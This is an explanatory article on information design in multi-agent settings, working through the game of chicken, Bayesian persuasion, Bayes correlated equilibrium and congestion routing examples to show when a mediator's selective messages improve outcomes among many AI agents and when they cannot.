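# Steering many AI agents by controlling what each one knows: when information design works and when it fails

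## What does it mean to steer agents by controlling what they know?

Information design is the part of game theory that studies how one party, the mediator (also called the designer), can influence others just by choosing what each of them learns. The mediator sends messages but doesn't set rules, charge prices or punish anyone. The agents who receive the messages do whatever best serves their own goals. Economists developed the theory for people and firms. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) lists uses that include traffic routing, school grades and bank stress tests.

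Applying information design to AI agents is newer. An AI agent here is a large language model that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and reads the result. Whatever it reads goes into its context, the text the model works from. In June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX announced a marketplace where agents with different owners hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). The operator of such a marketplace cannot rewrite the goals that other companies gave their agents, but it may be able to decide which listings, forecasts and records of past deals enter each agent's context. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "federated governance" for the general situation, where several organisations put agents into a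 shared environment under agreed rules and none of them controls the whole environment.

What agents know can matter more than how skillfully they act. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents haggled over second-hand books. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. In other research, the operator deliberately steers agents by controlling their information. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) treats the operator as an "information architect" who sets what each agent may observe about the others without changing their incentives. In *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (2026), a central orchestrator chooses everything each agent receives at each turn, but the agent produces the action,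 and the orchestrator has to infer what the agent wants.

### A mediator for the game of chicken

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions, and what each player knows. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing language-model systems under much the same headings. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of action for every player, possibly a random one, where no player can do better by changing only their own choice. The state is a fact that affects payoffs and that players may not know, such as whether a road is blocked. A signal is a message to a player, and a player's prior is the probability it gives each state before any signal arrives.

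A mediator can be useful even when there is no hidden state. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrated this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to yield or dare. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff.

| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
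| Row dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and gets a payoff of 7, while the other yields and gets 2. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3 and gets 4⅔ on average, and they crash one time in nine.

Suppose a mediator picks one of three pairs of actions with equal probability: (yield, yield), (yield, dare) or (dare, yield). It then privately tells each driver only that driver's own part. A driver who hears "dare" knows the other heard "yield", so daring earns 7 and yielding would earn 6. If a driver hears "yield", the other is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare", so yielding earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and daring would earn (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore follow whichever recommendation they get. They never crash, and each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. No Nash equilibrium, or average of Nash equilibria,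 gives both drivers that much.

This plan is a correlated equilibrium, a random plan of recommendations that every player wants to follow as long as the others do. Obedience is the condition that following a recommendation is the player's best choice, given what the recommendation reveals.

The plan depends on privacy. If the mediator read both parts aloud, then after the draw (yield, yield) each driver would know that the other was about to yield, and would dare. With public announcements the drivers can only take turns among the Nash equilibria, which gives them at most 4⅔ each if they share equally. The private plan is also limited by what the drivers are willing to obey. The mediator can raise the chance of (yield, yield) from a third to a half, with a quarter on each of the other two pairs, and each driver then averages 5.25. If the chance were any higher, a driver told to yield would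 dare, betting that the other would yield, so the mediator cannot get them the 6 each that they would earn by both yielding every time.

### When the mediator knows something the agents do not

In the game of chicken, the mediator could tell the players only about the result of its own dice roll. A mediator often knows more, and can then also choose how much of the state to reveal.

Bergemann and Morris work through a single-agent example that goes back to Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, who named the problem Bayesian persuasion in a 2011 paper. A government wants a firm to invest. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability. The firm earns 0.55 if it invests in good conditions, loses 1 if it invests in bad ones, and earns nothing if it stays out. Without information from the government, the firm expects to lose 0.225 by investing, so it stays out. If the government always reveals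 the conditions, the firm invests half the time.

The government can better achieve its own goal by recommending investment whenever conditions are good and in 55% of the cases when they are bad. A firm that hears "invest" then puts the chance of good conditions at about 65%, the point where investing breaks even, so it has no reason to disobey. The firm therefore invests 77.5% of the time. It knows the government's rule and makes no mistake, but it cannot tell which recommendations were made in good conditions and which in bad.

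With several agents, the general notion is Bayes correlated equilibrium, or BCE. Write θ for the state, ψ(θ) for its prior probability, a for a list of everyone's actions, and uᵢ for agent i's payoff. The mediator commits in advance to a rule σ(a | θ), the probability that it recommends the list a in state θ, and it tells each agent only that agent's own entry, aᵢ. The rule is a BCE if, for every agent i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative a′ᵢ,

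Σ ψ(θ) σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions and the sum runs over every θ and every a₋ᵢ. In words: average over everything that might be going on when agent i hears aᵢ, and aᵢ has to do at least as well as any substitute. For the firm, if the government always recommends investment in good conditions and does so with probability p in bad ones, the inequality is ½ × 0.55 − ½ × p ≥ 0, which is where the 55% comes from. With only one possible state, a BCE is just a correlated equilibrium.

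Agents may also already have private information. The rule can then depend on that information too, and the inequality must hold for each thing an agent might already know. This usually reduces the mediator's influence, though not always. If the firm had a private tip that was right 60% of the time, it would still stay out whichever way the tip pointed, so the government would lose no influence. Once the tip is right more than about 65% of the time, the firm starts to act on it, and the government can bring about a narrower range of outcomes. When the tip is always right, the government has no influence left.

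With two firms, the government must also decide whether to tell both the same thing. Suppose each firm earns an extra 0.05 if both invest. The government then gets the most investment by sending one public signal, which leads both firms to invest whenever conditions are good and about 63% of the time when conditions are bad. If each firm instead loses 0.05 when both invest, separate private signals work better, and in bad conditions exactly one firm invests, chosen at random by the government. Crowded roads and busy servers resemble the second case.

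### Why recommendations are enough

A theory in which the mediator only recommends actions also covers mediators that send maps, forecasts or any other information. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, proved that the BCE outcomes are exactly the outcomes that can arise in equilibrium when agents may receive extra signals of any kind.

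The proof is a revelation argument that applies to any information policy and any equilibrium of the game it creates. If an agent takes the left road after signal 1 or signal 2, and the right road after signal 3, the designer can replace the first two signals with the word "left" and the third with "right". The agent who hears "left" can no longer tell signal 1 from signal 2. But left was the best choice after either signal, so it is still the best choice for an agent who knows only that one of the two arrived. Doing this for every agent leaves the outcome unchanged and produces recommendations that everyone obeys. The converse holds because a recommendation is itself a signal and obedience is the equilibrium condition.

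This makes the design problem far more manageable, because the designer doesn't have to search through all conceivable messages. The obedience inequalities are linear in the probabilities σ(a | θ), so finding the best rule is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. But the program can be very large. Thirty agents with two actions each already have over a billion possible action lists per state. Theories of very large populations instead track the flow, meaning the share of agents taking each action.

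The definition above also assumes that everyone acts once, simultaneously. *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) extends the result to agents who act in several rounds, provided that the mediator makes recommendations at every point the play might reach. Over several rounds, the mediator can also disclose or hide what other agents have already done. In the paper's opening example, a second player moves without seeing the first player's choice, and both get a payoff of 1. If the mediator reveals the choice, both can get 2. If the mediator instead privately suggests a randomly chosen move to the first player and tells the second player only whether the first complied, the first player gets 2.5 on average and the second gets 1.

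### What else a mediator might be able to do

Giving agents information is the weakest power that game theorists give to mediators, and the only one that counts as pure information design.

Many mediators also have to collect reports from the agents. The definition of Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) lets the mediator's rule depend on what the agents privately know without having to ask them. When the mediator does have to ask, the agents need a reason to answer truthfully as well as a reason to obey. Economists call an outcome a communication equilibrium if no agent can gain by lying, disobeying, or doing both. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) give the example of RealPage, whose software combined non-public data from competing landlords and recommended rents to them. In their model of firms that set prices, a mediator can never get useful reports about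 private costs. A high-cost firm wants to charge more itself but gains less when its rivals do, because its margin is thin, and no set of recommendations can reward honesty given both incentives. Reports about private demand can be useful, but only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Whenever pooling information could raise the firms' joint payoff, a mediator that has to ask for the information cannot achieve the full gain.

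A mediator that can also pay agents can get them to play in ways they otherwise would not. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) covers such mediators.

The strongest option is a mediator that acts on an agent's behalf. *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* (Forges and Ray, 2024) discusses a game with three actions per player in which the only correlated equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3, so recommendations cannot improve on that. Each player could instead delegate the decision to a device that picks, with equal probability, one of three action pairs with payoffs (3, 3), (7, 2) and (2, 7). If both delegate, each gets 4 on average. A player who refuses while the other delegates gets at most 8/3, so both delegate. If the same device only gave advice, they would ignore it. *CoopEval* (2026) includes this kind of mediator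 among its tests of language-model agents. The agents propose the mediators themselves, and each mediator's full plan is public before anyone decides whether to delegate.

### What "safe" means

An equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, so even a price-fixing ring can be one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination among agents with the same goal, conflict among agents with different goals, and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete.

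So the designer needs an objective, v(a, θ), which scores every combination of actions in every state, and then picks the BCE with the highest expected score. "Safe" here means that this expected score is high. This is a thin notion of safety, and it depends heavily on who writes v. The rule that maximised investment gave the firm an average payoff of zero, the same as with no information, whereas telling it the truth would have given it 0.275. The obedience inequality was the same in both cases, and only the objective differed. Likewise, a designer who cares only about avoiding crashes would be as content with the lopsided equilibrium of chicken, which gives one driver 7 and the other 2, as with the mediator's even-handed plan.

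A good score on paper carries over to real agents only under some fairly demanding assumptions:

- The mediator and the agents share one prior, so that they disagree about the state only when they have seen different things.
- The mediator knows the agents' goals.
- Agents update their beliefs by Bayes's rule and then choose the best action. Human subjects in laboratories do mostly follow a mediator's recommendations, Forges and Ray report, but it is hard to tell whether they do so for the reasons in the theory.
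- Agents have no other channel. They do not compare messages with one another, and they have no outside source that the mediator has failed to take into account.
- The mediator commits to its rule before it learns the state, and the agents trust it to keep to that rule.
- If the game has several equilibria, the agents play the one that the mediator prefers. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, proved that with a hidden state, recommendations are enough in every game only for a designer who assumes this. A bare recommendation can leave out the very fact that would have ruled out a bad equilibrium.

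## How can withholding information improve outcomes among very many agents?

If costs depend only on how many agents take each action, a mediator can plan for those counts instead of every possible list of actions. With thirty agents and two actions, there are only 31 cases, from nobody taking the first action to everybody taking it. The theory gets even simpler as the population grows.

### Games in which no single agent matters

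A game is anonymous if an agent's cost depends on its own action, the state and the share of agents taking each action, but not on which agents they are. The list of these shares is called the flow. A game is nonatomic if it has so many agents that one agent changing its action doesn't change the flow. Commuters choosing between roads roughly fit both definitions, and so do programs choosing between shared servers.

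A Wardrop equilibrium is a flow at which every action in use has the lowest available cost. J. G. Wardrop described the idea for road traffic in 1952. It is the nonatomic form of Nash equilibrium, and is simpler because an agent thinking of switching can treat the flow as fixed.

Here is a small example with two routes, A and B, and two equally likely states. A share y of the agents takes A.

| | Cost of A | Cost of B |
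|---|---|---|
| Good state | y | 1 |
| Bad state | y + 3/2 | 1 |

A is a short road that slows down as it fills, and in the bad state an accident adds a delay of 3/2. B is a long road that never gets crowded.

If the agents know only that the states are equally likely, they expect A to cost y + 3/4, so a quarter of them take it, which makes its expected cost equal to B's. The average cost is 1. If everyone learns the state, they all take A in the good state and B in the bad state. The cost is 1 in both cases, so the average is still 1.

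No other public signal does better. A public signal leaves every agent with the same probability p that the state is bad, so they expect A to cost y + 3p/2. If 3p/2 is less than 1, agents join A until its expected cost reaches 1. If 3p/2 is at least 1, they all take B. The average cost is 1 in both cases, however accurate the signal is.

Each agent who joins A slows down everyone else on it, but ignores that delay when choosing a road. In the good state, the average travel time across all agents is y × y + (1 − y) × 1. This is lowest at y = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. But A is still the faster road at that point, so informed agents keep joining until y = 1, when A is no faster than the other road. In the bad state, the average is lowest when no one takes A, and it equals 1. The lowest possible average over the two states is therefore (3/4 + 1)/2 = 7/8.

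A mediator can reach 7/8 with private messages. In the good state, it tells a randomly chosen half of the agents to take A and the other half to take B. In the bad state, it tells everyone to take B.

Obeying minimizes each agent's expected cost. An agent who hears "A" knows that the state is good and that half the agents are on A, so its cost is 1/2 on A and would be 1 on B. An agent hears "B" half the time in the good state and every time in the bad state, so one who hears "B" gives the good state a probability of (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3. If it took A, its cost would be 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 3/2 with probability 2/3, or 7/6 on average. Its cost on B is 1, so it stays on B.

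Here the agents benefit from the mediator's secrecy, whereas in the investment example the government's policy left the firm no better off than if it had known nothing. No agent ever pays more than 1, and a quarter of the time each pays only 1/2. If the agents could vote on the policy before learning anything, they would all vote for it.

The wording of the messages matters too. The mediator could instead tell a random half of the agents the true state and tell the other half nothing. The flow would be the same, but the uninformed agents would give each state a probability of 1/2 and expect A to cost (1/2 + 3/2)/2 = 1, the same as B. When the mediator says "B" both to the agents it is keeping off a good road and to those it is warning about a bad one, they expect A to cost 7/6, so they have a reason to obey.

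### The obedience condition for a whole population

Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2025), in *Correlated Equilibria in Large Anonymous Bayesian Games*, gave the general form of this reasoning, which they call Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium, or BCWE. Write x for a flow, x(a) for the share of agents taking action a, and c(a, x, θ) for the cost of a when the flow is x and the state is θ. As before, ψ(θ) is the prior probability of the state. The mediator commits to a rule μ(x | θ), the probability that it chooses flow x in state θ. It then recommends each action a to a randomly chosen share x(a) of the agents. The rule is a BCWE if, for every pair of actions a and b,

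Σ ψ(θ) μ(x | θ) x(a) [c(a, x, θ) − c(b, x, θ)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over every state and every flow that the rule might choose. (If the rule can choose from a continuum of flows, an integral replaces the sum over flows.)

The inequality requires that, among agents who hear a, taking a costs no more on average than taking b. Following Bayes's rule, the factor x(a) gives more weight to situations where many agents hear a, because an agent is more likely to hear a in those situations. Both costs in the bracket use the same flow x because one agent's switch does not change the flow. This is the main difference from the inequality for Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE), where a deviating agent may change what everyone else experiences.

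The two-route game has two of these inequalities. For recommendation A, the left-hand side is 1/2 × 1/2 × (1/2 − 1) = −1/8. For B, the good state contributes 1/2 × 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/8 and the bad state contributes 1/2 × 1 × (1 − 3/2) = −1/4, for a total of −1/8. Neither is positive, so the policy is a BCWE. Telling everyone the state or telling no one anything also leads to a BCWE, but one with a higher cost.

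### Do infinite populations tell us about finite ones?

Koessler and colleagues proved that large finite populations behave in nearly the same way as the infinite population in the theory, which makes the theory useful for real populations. They give each agent in a finite game a weight, which is its share of the flow, and let the largest weight shrink towards zero. If the BCE outcomes of these games approach a limit, the limit is a BCWE. An agent in a finite game who switches from a to b shifts the flow by its own weight, so it compares costs at two slightly different flows. Because costs are continuous, the effect of that shift on costs disappears as the weight approaches zero.

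Conversely, every BCWE is the limit of BCEs that are only approximate, meaning that an agent may gain by disobeying, but by an amount that shrinks to zero. To construct an approximate BCE, the mediator draws a flow, rounds each share to a whole number of agents, and recommends each action to that many randomly chosen agents.

In the two-route game, the mediator's policy is an exact BCE for any even number of agents. With ten agents, five of them hear "A" in the good state. An agent who hears "B" but takes A anyway adds 1/10 to the cost of A. Its expected cost is then about 1.27, compared with 7/6 in an infinite population, so it has even less reason to switch.

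In the good state, the mediator can flip a separate coin for each agent instead of selecting exactly half of them. The share on A then varies around one half, which raises the average cost from 7/8 to 7/8 + 1/(8n) with n agents. For a hundred agents, that is 0.876 instead of 0.875. *Information Design in Large Anonymous Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, proves more generally that if the messages are independent once the state is fixed, the flow in each state converges to a single value as the agents' weights vanish.

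These results require each agent to have a negligible effect on the total. A company that coordinates a third of the traffic doesn't meet that condition, and it will take into account some of the congestion it causes. *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information* (2026) proves that a unique equilibrium exists when a coordinated fleet and selfish users share a road network, but it leaves for future work the question of what a planner should tell them.

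### Why a mediator needs only a few flows

In principle, a rule could spread its choices over infinitely many flows. Koessler and colleagues showed that an optimal one never has to.

With two actions, only five averages matter for any policy. One is the designer's expected cost. The other four come from the obedience inequalities, one for each pair of a recommended action and an action the agent might take. Two policies with the same five averages have the same expected cost, and either both satisfy the obedience inequalities or neither does. By Carathéodory's theorem, an average of many points in a space with few dimensions is also an average of just a few of those points. Five plans are therefore always enough, where a plan assigns one flow to each state. With two states, the mediator needs at most ten flows.

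In general, for agents who all have the same actions and costs, the limit on the number of flows is the number of states multiplied by one more than the square of the number of actions. This limit doesn't depend on the number of agents. The best policy can use fewer flows than the limit allows. In the two-route game, it uses only two, one for each state.

The recommendations are also fairly simple to send. In *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games*, by Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2025), the mediator divides the population into equal groups and sends one message to each group. Two groups are enough for the two-route game. In the good state, the mediator picks one at random and sends it to A. If the shares the mediator wants are not exact fractions, it can get as close as it likes by using more groups. The paper also proves that in games like this one the agents have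 no other equilibrium.

### What a mediator may have to give up

In the two-route game, the agents are willing to follow the best possible plan. In other games, agents often refuse the best plan, so the mediator has to make it worse until they will follow it.

Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with firms deciding whether to enter a market. Each entrant sells one unit at a price equal to 1 minus the share of firms that enter. In one case, production costs nothing with probability 3/4 and costs 1 with probability 1/4. Under any public signal, firms keep entering until there is no profit left. If a mediator could give orders, it would have half the firms enter when production is free and none enter otherwise, for an expected total profit of 3/16.

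The firms would not obey that plan, because a firm told to stay out can't lose by entering. If production is free, entering is profitable. If production is costly, the market is empty, so the price is 1 and the firm breaks even.

The best plan that the firms will obey has three quarters of them enter when production is free and one quarter enter when it is costly. The firms that enter when production is costly lose money, but their entry pushes the price below cost, so a firm that ignores the advice to stay out risks a loss. The expected total profit is 1/8, two thirds of what the mediator could get by giving orders. The plan serves the firms at the expense of their customers, who pay 1/4 when production is free but would have paid nothing if the firms had known the state.

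Sometimes the mediator also has to randomise over the flow. In another of their examples, a platform is useful only when it is moderately busy. Staying out gives a payoff of 1. Joining gives a payoff of 4y when the share y of agents who join is at most a half, and 4(1 − y) when it is larger. In equilibrium, nobody joins, a quarter join or three quarters join, and the average payoff is 1 in each case.

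A mediator can do better by inviting nobody a third of the time and a random half of the users the rest of the time. Invited users join and earn 2. Uninvited users can't tell whether the platform is empty or half full. The two are equally likely, so joining would pay 0 or 2, an average of 1, which is no better than staying out. The average payoff rises to 4/3. This game has no hidden state, so users are uncertain only about what other users are doing. In ordinary congestion games, where extra users never make an option better, a mediator can't improve the outcome without a hidden state to exploit.

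### When do private messages beat public ones in routing games?

In *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (2017, reprinted 2025), Das, Kamenica and Mirka showed that well-chosen information can reduce congestion when road conditions are uncertain. Later research has examined when it can remove all the waste that selfish routing causes.

In *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis studied a safe road and a risky one, where the delay on each grows in proportion to its traffic. If drivers learn exactly how much better or worse the risky road is, their choices shift traffic twice as far from an even split as is efficient. As a result, telling everyone the road's condition gives the same expected welfare as telling nobody, as long as both roads are always in use. Private recommendations can achieve the efficient outcome when the uncertainty about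 the risky road is large compared with the expected difference between the two roads.

Uncertainty can help because a recommendation influences agents only if ignoring it is risky. Suppose that the accident in the two-route game adds a delay of 1.1 instead of 1.5. The ideal plan still sends half the agents to A in the good state and none in the bad one. But an agent told to take B now expects A to cost 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 1.1 = 0.9, so it disobeys. The ideal plan works only if the delay is at least 1.25. With a delay of 1.1, the mediator can still reduce the average cost to about 0.89 by sending 68% of the agents to A in the good state and none in the bad one. That is worse than the ideal plan's 0.875, but much better than 1.

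*Information design in Bayesian routing games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023) found the same benefit from uncertainty on two parallel links whose delays increase linearly with traffic. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) worked out exactly when private messages can achieve the optimum on a wider class of networks. Its theorem assumes that every link slows down with traffic and that the best flow always uses every route, so it doesn't cover the two-route game above.

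In one example, the first link costs 2 plus its share of the traffic. The second costs 1.8 plus its share, plus or minus x with equal probability. Full information and no information both give an average cost of 2.4, whatever x is. The lowest possible average cost is 2.395 − x²/8, and private messages from a mediator achieve it exactly when x is at least 0.6. For smaller positive x, the messages lower the average cost but not to the minimum. At x = 0 they have no effect, because the second link's cost is no longer uncertain. The savings are modest even at x = 0.8, the largest value in the example, where the mediator cuts the average cost from 2.4 to 2.315, or about 3.5%.

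Private messages always reach the optimum with two links that are equally good on average when empty, but not always with three links. Ambrogio and colleagues describe a three-link network where one link has a fixed empty-road time and a single random shock, such as bad weather, affects one of the other links w times as strongly as the other. Private messages cannot reach the optimum in this network if w is between 1 and 2.

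This happens because drivers infer the weather from the recommendation. In this range, the efficient plan sends more drivers to the first link when the weather is good, so a driver told to take that link concludes that the weather is probably good. But good weather helps the second link even more, so the driver takes that one instead.

Public messages, which tell every agent the same thing, help much less on many networks. In *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand*, Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues (2023) studied drivers who share one origin and one destination and are unsure how much traffic there will be. They proved that full disclosure is always the best policy for public messages if the network is series-parallel, meaning it can be built by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side. On any other network, withholding some information is better for some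 travel times and traffic levels. Full disclosure was still usually best in their tests on real road networks, which weren't series-parallel. So a mediator will usually have to tell different agents different things to gain by withholding information.

Withholding information from all drivers can still help when they start from different places. In the simplest version of an example from *The Power of Signaling* (Nachbar and Xu, 2020), half the drivers start at a junction with a road to the destination. The travel time on that road equals the share of all drivers using it. The other half start elsewhere and have their own direct road, which takes 1 unit of time. Two connecting roads lead from the second starting point to the junction. One takes no time and the other takes 2 units, but drivers don't know which is which. If they find out, the second group all take the faster connection and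 crowd the first group's road, so everyone's trip takes 1 unit. If they don't, the connections are too risky to try, each group keeps to its own road, and the average trip takes 3/4 of a unit.

*Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports a more mixed result from a laboratory experiment. Giving information to all users made outcomes worse in the short run, which fits the idea that informed users overreact. Over a longer period the participants adjusted, and outcomes were then more efficient when some or all of them had information than when nobody did. This later improvement suggests that a planner shouldn't judge a disclosure policy by its early results.

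### How much is there to gain?

The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. It measures how much a group loses because its members act selfishly. In the good state of the two-route game, it is 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3. In the bad state, it is 1 because selfish agents already minimize the total cost.

Nachbar and Xu proved that this ratio limits how much any signalling scheme can improve on full disclosure. If costs are never negative and the designer wants to minimise total cost, no scheme can beat full disclosure by a factor greater than the largest price of anarchy in any state.

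Let r be that largest ratio. Under any scheme, the total cost in a given state is at least the minimum possible in that state. Under full disclosure, the agents know the state and play one of its equilibria, whose total cost is at most r times that minimum. Averaged over the states, the total cost under full disclosure is therefore at most r times the total cost under any other scheme. The proof doesn't rely on obedience, so it also covers a more powerful kind of mediator, where agents must decide whether to follow the recommendation before they hear it.

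For the two-route game, the theorem limits the gain to a factor of 4/3. The actual gain is 1 ÷ (7/8) = 8/7, or about 1.14, even though the mediator achieves the best possible outcome in both states. The gain is below 4/3 because the theorem's limit is based on the worst state, and half the time the agents are in a state where there is nothing to improve.

A small change to the game brings the gain up to the limit. Following another of Nachbar and Xu's examples, suppose that there are three roads. B still costs 1. Of the other two, the good road costs as much as its share of the traffic and the bad road costs 2, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Every public signal again leaves the average cost at 1. If the mediator instead tells a random half of the agents which road is good, those agents take it at a cost of 1/2 each. The other agents take B, because guessing which road is good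 would cost them 1.25 on average. The average cost is 3/4 in both states, so the gain is exactly 4/3.

A mediator can help more when roads clog more sharply. If travel time on the good road equals the fourth power of its share of the traffic, the best share is about 67%, and the mediator cuts the average travel time from 1 to about 0.47, a factor of 2.15. This factor grows without limit as the power increases. When travel time rises linearly with traffic, a classic result by Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos caps the price of anarchy in routing games at 4/3, so even the best mediator can cut the average travel time under full disclosure by at most a quarter.

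Full disclosure is therefore a reasonable fallback for a planner who can't work out anything better. In routing games with straight-line costs and an unknown state, it guarantees a result within a factor of 4/3 of the optimal scheme and requires no computation. Griesbach and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

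These ratios depend partly on travel time that the mediator can't change. If every journey in the two-route game took 10 units longer, the mediator would still save 1/8 of a unit per agent, but the gain would drop from 14% to about 1%. The ratios also depend on using full disclosure as the baseline. Nachbar and Xu showed that the possible gain from a good information policy has no upper limit when the baseline is telling agents nothing. For example, suppose one of two roads takes no time, the other takes 1 unit, and neither gets congested. Agents who don't know which is which spend 1/2 of a unit on average, while agents who do know spend no time at all.

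## When can a mediator change nothing?

In the two-route game, private messages cut the average cost from 1 to 7/8 because an agent who heard "B" couldn't tell whether A was in its good or bad state. If everyone already knows the state, that doubt is gone, and the mediator can only randomise over who goes where. This helped the two drivers in the game of chicken, but it makes no difference when a very large crowd is choosing between congested roads.

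Koessler and colleagues proved this for a broad class of games. They use two kinds of mediated equilibrium. A correlated Wardrop equilibrium is a Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium (BCWE) in a game with only one possible state, so the mediator picks a flow at random and every agent wants to follow its recommendation. In a coarse correlated Wardrop equilibrium, each agent must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation, and an agent who declines has to choose an action without it. If μ is the mediator's probability distribution over flows, the coarse condition is that for every action b,

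average over μ of Σ x(a) c(a, x) ≤ average over μ of c(b, x),

where the sum runs over all actions a. The left-hand side is the expected cost for an agent who signs up, and the right-hand side is the expected cost for an agent who always takes b. This condition is easier to meet than obedience, so a mediator who can demand a decision in advance has at least as many outcomes to choose from.

The theorem is that if a nonatomic game has complete information and a convex potential (defined below), every correlated or coarse correlated Wardrop equilibrium is a mixture of ordinary Wardrop equilibria. The cost to an agent of the actions in use is also the same across all these equilibria.

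A mediator that mixes Wardrop equilibria only chooses among outcomes that the agents could have reached without it. If there is only one equilibrium flow, the mediator has no influence, whatever its objective. If there are several, it can choose between them, but the agents' travel times are the same in all of them. For example, if two roads always take one unit of time each, the mediator can decide which one gets the traffic. This may matter to people who live beside the roads, but every driver's trip still takes one unit of time.

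A hijacked or badly designed mediator can't raise the agents' costs in these games either, as long as each agent follows only the recommendations that serve it. Some other games lack this protection. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (Mitsche, Saad and Saia, 2013) cites an earlier result that the worst correlated equilibrium can have twice the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium in a game with two players and two actions, and that this ratio has no upper limit in larger games.

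Both of the theorem's conditions are necessary. A mediator can change the outcome of a game with complete information if the game has no convex potential. It can also change the outcome when the game has a convex potential in every state but agents don't know the state.

### What is a convex potential?

A potential is a function Φ of the flow x that satisfies ∂Φ/∂x(a) = c(a, x) for every action a, where c(a, x) is the cost of a to an agent. If a small share ε of the agents moves from a to b, Φ changes by about ε[c(b, x) − c(a, x)], so Φ falls whenever a few agents switch to a lower-cost action.

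Every congestion game has a potential. Write xₑ for the load on road e and cₑ for the cost of using it. Then

Φ(x) = Σ ∫₀^{xₑ} cₑ(u) du,

where the sum runs over all the roads. To picture the integral, imagine drivers entering an empty road one at a time, each paying the travel time at the moment of entry. The integral adds up those payments. It leaves out the delay that each new driver causes for those already there.

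A function is convex if it is bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It can have a flat bottom but not two separate dips. If a road's travel time never falls as traffic increases, the integral of that travel time is convex because its slope never falls. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so ordinary routing games meet this condition.

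In the good state of the two-route game, the potential is Φ(y) = y²/2 + (1 − y), where y is the share of agents on A. It is lowest at y = 1, the selfish equilibrium. The average delay is y² + (1 − y), which is lowest at y = 1/2. The formulas differ only in the factor of 1/2 on the first term, because the potential leaves out the delays.

### Why the theorem is true

The first step is to show that the Wardrop equilibria are exactly the flows that minimize Φ. If some agents could do better with another action, moving a few of them to it lowers Φ, so the flow wasn't a minimum. Conversely, no small move lowers Φ at a Wardrop equilibrium, and because Φ is bowl-shaped, the equilibrium must then minimize Φ over all flows.

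Now take any flow x that the mediator might choose, and let z be a flow at the bottom. A convex function never drops below its tangents, so

Φ(z) ≥ Φ(x) + Σ [z(a) − x(a)] c(a, x).

Rearranging gives

Σ x(a) c(a, x) − Σ z(a) c(a, x) ≥ Φ(x) − Φ(z).

The first sum is the average cost of obeying when the flow is x. The second is one agent's expected cost if it ignores the mediator and picks each action a with probability z(a). The flow stays at x in both sums because one agent's choice doesn't affect it.

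We can average this inequality over all the flows the mediator might choose. If the mediator chooses flows above the bottom of the bowl with positive probability, the right-hand side is positive, so an agent would do better by ignoring the mediator. That agent's random choice is an average of fixed actions, so at least one fixed action must also be better than obeying, which contradicts the coarse condition. The mediator can therefore choose only flows at the bottom, which are Wardrop equilibria.

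Finally, Koessler and colleagues show that all these equilibria have the same costs. They use Lagrange multipliers, which are numbers that optimisation theory attaches to constraints. The constraint here is that the shares add up to one, and its multiplier equals the cost of the actions in use. In a convex problem, a multiplier that works for one solution works for every solution, so the cost is the same in every equilibrium.

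### The two-route game when everyone knows the state

The result in the good state also follows from a short calculation. Let y be the share of agents who hear "A". An agent who hears "B" pays 1 and would save 1 − y by switching to A. A share 1 − y of the agents hear "B", so obedience requires the average of (1 − y)² over the mediator's randomisation to be zero or less. A square is never negative, so y must always equal 1. Everyone therefore takes A and pays 1, however the mediator randomises.

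Asking agents to commit in advance doesn't help. Agents who sign up have a travel time of y² + (1 − y) on average, while an agent who declines and always takes A has a travel time of y on average. The first average exceeds the second unless the average of (1 − y)² is again zero. If the mediator tries to send half the agents each way, participants have an average travel time of 3/4, but an agent who stays out and takes A has a travel time of 1/2.

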